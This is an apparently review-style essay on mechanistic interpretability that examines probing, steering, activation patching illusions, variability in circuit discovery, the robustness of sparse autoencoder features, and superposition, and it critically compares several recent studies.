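Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed amnesic probing, which removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues set out the procedure. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

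$$\tilde h = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The probe for "The keys to the cabinet" used only the first coordinate, so removing its direction turns (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.1) into (0, −0.2, 1.4, 0.1). A new probe may still detect whether the subject is singular or plural along another direction, so an early method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains further probes and removes their directions too. If the model then chooses verbs as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on the information the probes detected. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model depends on that property.

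A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because repeated removal can damage other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with random removals in three cases. In two of them, the random removals hurt performance on the model's main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP was not evidence that the model needed the property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE, two methods that remove a property more precisely.

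### The gap in current models

Many recent studies use steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why steering along the direction that a probe reads for a property can work badly, even if the model uses that property.

Suppose two numbers in an activation are $c + n$ and $n$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to recover $c$, so its direction is (1, −1). But a change in the concept affects only the first number, so it moves the activation along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second number, which doesn't depend on the concept.

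Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, $\Sigma$ measures how activations vary within each group, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how much the direction ignores that variation. If the noise in the example has variance 1, the formula gives $(1 + \lambda, -1)$. This approaches the probe's direction when $\lambda$ is small and the direction of the mean difference when $\lambda$ is large.

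Experiments on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed each model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the property.

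This limits what we can conclude from Xun's experiments in *Lagged Coupling* (2026). Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. After only 1,000 steps, a probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But steering along the probe's direction had a clearly different effect from steering along random directions in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, and in 4 of those 5 it made the answers worse.

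Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable. That may be right, but a mean difference might have steered them better. The results for random networks also suggest that a probe could be detecting little more than the words of the prompt this early in training. At that stage, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guessing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separately examined the parts of a truth probe's direction in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions wrongly and used an SAE to break its activations into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked highly on both flipped 13 to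 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment and 1% for random ones.

Part of this gap arose because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% on statements they had not used for the rankings. Their ranking by alignment also ignored how active each feature was. When they accounted for activity, the features that contributed most to the probe's score flipped 17.6% of the answers. The probe therefore used some of the information that the model used, but its weights did not reliably show which information that was.

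A medical study suggests a much larger gap. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They then tried to correct the misses by changing the model's activations. The best method added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had detected. Amplifying SAE features changed nothing, though this SAE had trained on only about 63,000 activations and was not very sparse, using an average of 1,455 features at once.

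The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues describe between the model's knowledge and its actions means little, because it subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things. The probe may also have separated the cases partly by who wrote them. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that used only this difference would catch 92% of the hazards and clear 73% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored higher, so it probably detected something about the hazards too, but the study can't show how much.

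The size of the gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method could recover a word's broader category in all four models tested, but that the same directions often gave only weak control over Qwen3 14B's predictions.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. Patching the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions changed the networks' counts, although probes could decode little about the count there. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

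### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching directly tests whether a network uses a representation, but the network can give the expected output after a patch for reasons unrelated to how it normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction.

Consider a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and has output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Its output is

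$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

Only the third number carries the signal to the output. The output does not depend on the first number, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected. The second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant.

To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher moves the activation $h$ until it matches the other input's activation $h'$ along $v$ and leaves everything else alone:

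$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$ and the researcher patches from $x' = 5$ along $(1, 1, 0)$. Scaled to length 1, this direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$:

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad 0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$$

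The output is what an input of 5 would give, so the network seems to store $x$ along $(1, 1, 0)$. Patching the first number alone gives $(5, 0, 1)$, with an output of 1, and patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching along the combined direction works because it takes the difference in the first number, which the output ignores, and adds half of it to the second number, which is normally 0.

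Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 small to see whether this happens in practice. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's activation separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research by Wang and colleagues had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a linear alignment map, here a single direction, to change the answer as intended when patched. They tried it on the MLP and on the residual stream in layer 8:

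| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

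A figure above 100% means that the patched model favored the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means that the patch pushed the model further toward the right name. The MLP direction behaves like $(1, 1, 0)$ in the toy network. Most of its effect depends on a disconnected part, which later layers don't use, and patching the whole MLP doesn't reproduce the effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, and they argue from this and other checks that the model uses this direction.

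They expect the problem to be common. A signal that passes between two attention heads also reaches any MLP between them. It affects the MLP's activations even if the MLP does nothing useful with it, and an MLP has enough neurons that some pattern of activity can produce almost any signal in its output. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, DAS could usually find an MLP direction that swapped one fact for another, such as the Eiffel Tower's city for the Colosseum's, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. This might explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

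### What the reply shows

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also classifies sound explanations as illusions. Geiger is also an author of the paper they are replying to. In the toy network, $(0, 0, 1)$ is plainly the right direction, and patching along it gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. The test removes the part of this direction that the output ignores, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the patch's effect, so the test classifies the right direction as an illusion.

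The same calculation for $(1, 1, 0)$ gives 2.6, so the bad direction does better on the test than the good one. The result also depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov and colleagues' code does. They expect rescaling to make the good direction look even worse. In this network it makes the good direction look better, because both directions then give an output of 5 and the test flags neither.

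Wu and colleagues argue that this is expected, because inputs make activations vary in many ways that later layers ignore, so nearly every direction has a disconnected part. They would call Makelov and colleagues' examples discoveries about how networks represent information rather than illusions.

They also find the experiments weak. GPT-2 small gets the names right about 92% of the time, so they regard a direction that flips 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything. A reduced preference for the right name can also be misleading, because the preference can drop by half without changing the answer, as when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may apply only to that pair.

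Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with names. Patching flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can produce the right output even if the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. They prove this with a toy network, so the point doesn't depend on their measurements in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues show that a direction can be the right one even if it loses its effect when its disconnected part is removed. Their dismissal of the MLP result is less convincing. A single part of a large model can matter without flipping the answer by itself, and a low flip rate doesn't explain why patching one direction in the MLP weakened the model's preference when patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it.

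*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses that comparison as a test. If patching the whole activation doesn't produce an effect, the network doesn't produce it either. In the toy network, patching the whole state gives $(5, 0, 5)$ and leaves the dormant number at zero. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails this test. The test also raises a question about the residual stream direction, which flipped 74.8% of answers, while patching the entire stream flipped only 54.8%. Training a direction to have a large effect can exaggerate that effect even when the direction is broadly right.

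Researchers still dispute how often dormant pathways mislead people in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues showing that ordinary patching, DAS and SAE reconstructions commonly push activations away from the values they naturally take. This is sometimes harmless, so an unnatural activation isn't enough to show that an experiment has gone wrong.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

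Finding a circuit takes thousands of interventions, and each depends on what the researcher puts in place of the activation they remove. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe a common automated method, ACDC. It treats every attention head and MLP as a node in a graph, joined by connections wherever one part reads what another has written. It runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the relevant clue. It then goes through the connections and replaces the value each one carries with its value from the corrupted run. If $C$ is the set of connections still in place, ACDC permanently removes a connection $e$ when

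$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full model}} \,\|\, p_{C \text{ without } e}\big) < \tau$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of next-word probabilities are, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. A higher threshold produces a smaller but less accurate circuit.

Researchers score a circuit by how well it performs when they ablate (knock out) everything outside it, how badly the model performs when they ablate the circuit, and how few connections it contains. They can ablate a connection by setting its value to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a corrupted input (resampling).

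Setting part of a model to zero and replacing it with its average can give opposite answers about whether that part matters. Suppose the part outputs 10 on every input, and later parts need that 10 to work. Setting it to zero breaks the model, so the part looks essential, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. A circuit that leaves it out would score badly with the first method and perfectly with the second. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues found circuit scores to be highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices of this kind, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit.

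Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any part of the circuit they are testing, including connections that the search removed. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of one small circuit by 85 percentage points in the largest model they tested. A circuit can therefore score well because of connections that the explanation leaves out.

### Different circuits that do the same job

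Makou and colleagues asked whether a model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words. Their main task was copying. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the model should predict "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. For each of these five word sets, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

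In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands shared only 37% of their combined connections, but circuits from repeated runs on the same band overlapped by only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

To test whether the differences mattered, they then took the connections that all five conditions shared, added those found for only one condition, and measured accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. This group included most of the attention heads known to perform copying.

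The same method might have missed real specialisation, so Makou and colleagues also tested it on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, either copying an answer from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model, circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Because the method detected specialisation here, its negative result on word frequency is much more credible.

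They found a similar pattern when the Pythia models chose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a distracting noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Connections specific to one frequency band helped with the other bands 94 to 99% as much as with their own.

However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. On the copying task, the largest model's circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They did not look for specialisation within a single attention head or MLP.

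### Different settings that give different conclusions

Mahale tested what happens when analysts study the same behaviour with different but defensible methods. This matters legally because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a company submits a circuit as evidence, a second analyst should be able to reach a compatible conclusion.

The study used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John. It tried 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, corrupted input, scoring measure, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, with every option taken from published code. Only 7,561 of these combinations produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely it is spread.

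Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1% of analyses) was that the behaviour depends on many parts, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few parts, mostly in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, claims still differed 27.5% of the time. This was lower than the 42.3% for random circuits, so the circuits do carry information about the model.

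Mahale also checked whether the circuits did the same job in spite of these differences. Two circuits agreed about 60.3% of the time on whether an example came out right. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance alone would produce about 59.7% agreement, so kappa was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale takes this as a direct answer to Makou and colleagues, because circuits that implement the same mechanism should succeed and fail on the same examples.

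### Why the two studies disagree

Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts but kept the search method and the type of ablation fixed within each main comparison, whereas Mahale changed the method. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and corrupted input, which Makou and colleagues held fixed, accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (measured on a logarithmic scale).

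The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of 32,491 possible connections, and at some sizes the circuits were right only about half the time, so they were unlikely to be interchangeable.

Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But at that accuracy, kappa depends on whether two circuits make the same few mistakes. Different ablations disturb a model in different ways, so two circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different examples. Mahale's result shows that the circuits' errors are unrelated, but it doesn't show that they reach their right answers by different steps.

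Makou and colleagues also lack strong evidence about individual examples. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples, but they did not correct for chance agreement. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Makou and colleagues' best evidence that their circuits share a mechanism comes from two tests that Mahale did not run. One showed that connections found for one band help almost equally with the others, and the other was run on models known to use two separate rules.

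The two findings are compatible because a fixed method can return many versions of one mechanism, while changing the method can produce circuits that support contradictory claims. Finding out whether those circuits also share a mechanism would require running Makou and colleagues' tests on the most accurate circuits from Mahale's different settings.

Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that recur. This should remove noise between runs, but it probably wouldn't have settled the disagreements in Mahale's study. In that study, fixing the random seed reduced the rate of conflicting claims by only 0.1 percentage points. Fixing the scoring measure reduced it by 13.8 points, but 59.4% of pairs still conflicted. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the search with different methods as well as different samples of prompts.

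## Whether explanations survive a change of input

Repeated searches may produce the same explanation only because they all used the same kind of text. Two properties that usually differ can coincide throughout a dataset, and an explanation based on the wrong one will then fit every example in that dataset but fail on other text.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and uses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that one neuron determines whether the model uses the masculine, and that in the texts a researcher has studied, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit those texts equally well, but only the first means that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. More texts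 like these can't show which explanation is right, but a sentence about a male nurse could.

Lee and colleagues also cite a real case from Kissane and colleagues, who used chat conversations to identify an SAE feature linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

### One neuron with several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning from Google researchers. They gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four datasets. For each final-layer neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences that activated it most in a given dataset.

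The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked what particular songs meant. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and those from online novels showed characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Someone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, but for only 14% of the random sets. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions also had patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

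"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, and in another dataset they come from a different region. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

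Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in a single dataset and for almost none in all four, but 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four. Most of the words in these pairs were very common, such as "can" and "is".

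### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A replacement network can also match the original on familiar inputs and diverge from it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which type of closing bracket comes next in sequences of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )". The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

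An attention head calculates how much to read from each earlier position by comparing lists of numbers. Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists in the second layer of a model trained on sequences of brackets, using the directions that captured the most variation over 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. The compression seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lose the finer distinctions that the model needed.

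Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction, in which the second layer read only the position with the highest score. This version matched the original model on new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did.

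A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the simplified part was an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in a function. Simplifying this head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

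Fitting the simplification on more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the simplification could still drop a feature that is weak in the activations but important on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues measured this imbalance in small networks. Friedman and colleagues also used small models, and they simplified only one component at a time.

### Rewording a sentence

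New programming languages are a large change. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a much smaller one, rewording a sentence while roughly keeping its meaning. They studied existing SAEs for five language models and transcoders for four of them. In each sentence from Wikipedia, they picked a target word with many dictionary senses and changed the text before it in one of three ways:

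- minor: replace one word with a synonym from a dictionary database
- medium: replace every content word with a synonym
- major: have a language model rephrase the sentence

They then compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

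For instance, if the top three features are "plural", "kitchen" and "furniture" before the change and "plural", "kitchen" and "storage" after it, the sets share two of four distinct features, so $J = 0.5$. With 20 features in each set, 15 shared features give $J = 15/25 = 0.6$, and 8 give $J = 8/32 = 0.25$.

The table shows the overlap in each model's worst layer:

| Model and replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
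|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

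When one word was replaced with a synonym, only about 8 or 9 of the top 20 SAE features remained in the top 20 in GPT-2's worst layer, compared with about 15 in Gemma 2 2B's. The average overlap across all layers was 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.78 for Gemma 2 2B.

These numbers come from a search for the worst case, not from averaging over real sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings of a sentence, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point where the top features changed most. If the original sentence gives the activation (0, 0) and two rewordings give (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which none of the three produces. Real rewordings may therefore change the features much less than the table shows. However, the search could have missed a point in the box where the features change even more.

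The same problem affects Ladner and Althoff's most striking example, a sentence about someone who cultures a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's SAE concerned biology, and all four disappeared after what they call a minor synonym attack, which included replacing "someone" with "somebody". But this happened at a point in the box that Ladner and Althoff had found by deliberately suppressing those features, so the example doesn't show that anyone could hide them by typing "somebody".

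### A guaranteed limit on the gap

The top features could stay the same while the SAE copied the model badly, so Ladner and Althoff also measured how far the two can differ. They call an SAE $\delta$-equivalent to the model at a layer if

$$\lVert h - \text{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every activation } h \text{ in the box}$$

The left side is the largest error in any single number of the activation. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and the output of the MLP it imitates.

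Nobody can test every point in a box, so they used a verifier, a program that calculates limits for the whole box at once. Suppose the activation is one number $h$ between 1 and 2, and the SAE returns $0.9h$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.8. If the verifier treated the two numbers as independent, it would have to allow for an activation of 2 and an output of 0.9, an error of 1.1. If it takes into account that both depend on the same $h$, the error is $0.1h$, which is at most 0.2. Real networks also contain steps such as ReLU, which the verifier replaces with a straight line and a margin of error. The resulting limit always holds, but it may be larger than necessary.

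For GPT-2's SAE, the limit was typically below 1 in layer 1 and much higher in later layers. The largest errors Ladner and Althoff found also grew, so loose calculations were not the only reason for the increase.

They then retrained the layer 6 SAE with a penalty on the size of the set of all possible errors within the box. This cut the median limit by about 90%. It also reduced the number of features active on an average sentence from 74 to 14, which should make the SAE easier to read.

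The guarantee was still weak. The median limit after retraining was about 50, although the boxes typically extended no more than about 0.7 in any direction from their centre. In tests with very small boxes, extending just 0.01, retraining weakened the guarantee, raising the median limit from 11 to 30. This is probably because the retrained SAE copied unaltered sentences less accurately, a drawback that Ladner and Althoff acknowledge.

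Retraining also did little to preserve the top features. The verifier can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three features passed this test. But this result is hard to interpret because the retrained SAE had only 14 active features on average, so the top 20 must often have included inactive ones.

### Fragile explanations and fragile models

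According to Ladner and Althoff, the SAE may not be responsible for every change in the explanations, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor rewordings. If replacing a word with a synonym changes what the model computes, a faithful explanation should change too.

| | Explanation stays the same | Explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's computation stays the same** | Correct | False alarm |
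| **Model's computation changes** | Missed change | Correct, if it reflects the real change |

Researchers need to compare the model and the explanation on the same inputs to find out which case applies. The 21% comes from real rewordings, while the overlaps come from the worst points in a box, so they can't show how often the features changed without a change in the model. A better test would run the rest of GPT-2 from those points and check its output. Even if the prediction stayed the same, the model could have reached it in a different way.

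Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token to disturb the SAE's features, then tested whether probes on the model's own activations could still detect the text's general topic or tone. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, so the SAE's description had changed much more than this information in the model. But a broad topic is easy to detect, and the features could have been responding to real changes in finer details.

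Ordinary synonyms had a milder effect. Replacing one word with a synonym left about 66 to 73% of the active features in place (a Jaccard index of roughly 0.5 to 0.6) and never switched off any of the strongest features that Li and colleagues tracked. It is therefore safer for a researcher to rely on a few strong features than on the whole list.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' sentence templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the task can be phrased in endless ways.

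Low overlap between circuits doesn't by itself show that a model works differently on different prompts. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few shared connections could do the same job, and that internal activations were interchangeable between prompts with rare and common words. However, Wu, Tonin and Cevher report one case in which an intervention based on one prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. Repeating that test across many pairs of templates would give much stronger evidence than measuring overlap.

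Sometimes the search method is at fault. In an example from *Query Circuits* (2025), a standard search on one prompt found no circuit that reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour, but searches on paraphrases found small circuits that reproduced it on the original prompt. The first search had evidently missed a usable circuit.

Circuits also vary when researchers draw a new sample of the same data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports an average Jaccard index of only 0.561 under one common way of resampling. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore compares the effects of rewording and resampling in models that rate text. In one test on Qwen 2.5 7B, circuits from the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65 to 70% for two halves of the same data and less than 5% for random circuits.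 That explanation survived the rewording, at least when only the instruction changed.

If a circuit really does change between inputs, the change can tell us something useful about the model. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the stability of a model's circuits helped predict how well the model would handle longer or differently structured problems.

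### Whether robust explanations are faithful

An explanation can be perfectly robust to changes of input and still be entirely wrong. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE with the same harmless features active on every input, so that its overlap score would always be 1, even if the model were dangerous. *φ-Table* (2025) notes a milder version of the problem, in which methods that make explanations less sensitive to small changes don't necessarily keep them faithful.

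Faithful explanations can also fail a test of robustness. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving the input from −0.001 to 0.001 changes the output from 0 to 1, so an accurate explanation of what the model is doing has to change too. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that methods that score how much each part of an input matters can't both follow the model closely at a sudden jump in its output and remain stable there.

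Lee and colleagues nevertheless argue that robust explanations tend to be faithful. Many incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour if they do not have to hold under new conditions. Requiring them to hold eliminates those that depended on accidents of the data, and whatever the remaining explanations have in common is more likely to be true of the model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness was an effective test of faithfulness.

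This is a good argument for testing explanations on varied inputs, but the strength of the evidence depends on which inputs researchers choose. A thousand rewordings about male doctors would fit both readings of the translation neuron. Lee and colleagues accept this, and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. They want explanations to make predictions for cases where rival explanations predict different results, such as the male nurse.

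Whether an explanation needs to be robust depends on what has to stay the same. In the model with a jump at zero, the list of active features may change abruptly as the input crosses zero, but the rule "output 1 if the input is above zero" is correct on both sides. Researchers can reasonably expect a general rule like this to hold when the input changes. They can expect a list of active features to stay the same only when the model's computation does.

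## Surveys of neurons and models built to be readable

The strongest examples for BERT's neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. Cases like this turned researchers away from reading single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence and that most neurons are legible as they are. Cammarata calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata's employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, has a commercial interest in the claim. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

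### Superposition, the older account

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also have such neurons. In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues described one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

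The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can store them as overlapping directions. Two neurons have room for three features if the directions are spread evenly around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and reading it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as only 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, which are often unrelated.

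On this account, the mixture of features in a neuron is close to arbitrary, because many other ways of packing them would have worked about as well. Researchers would have to unpack the features before they could study the network, and they developed SAEs to do this. But Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, since such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

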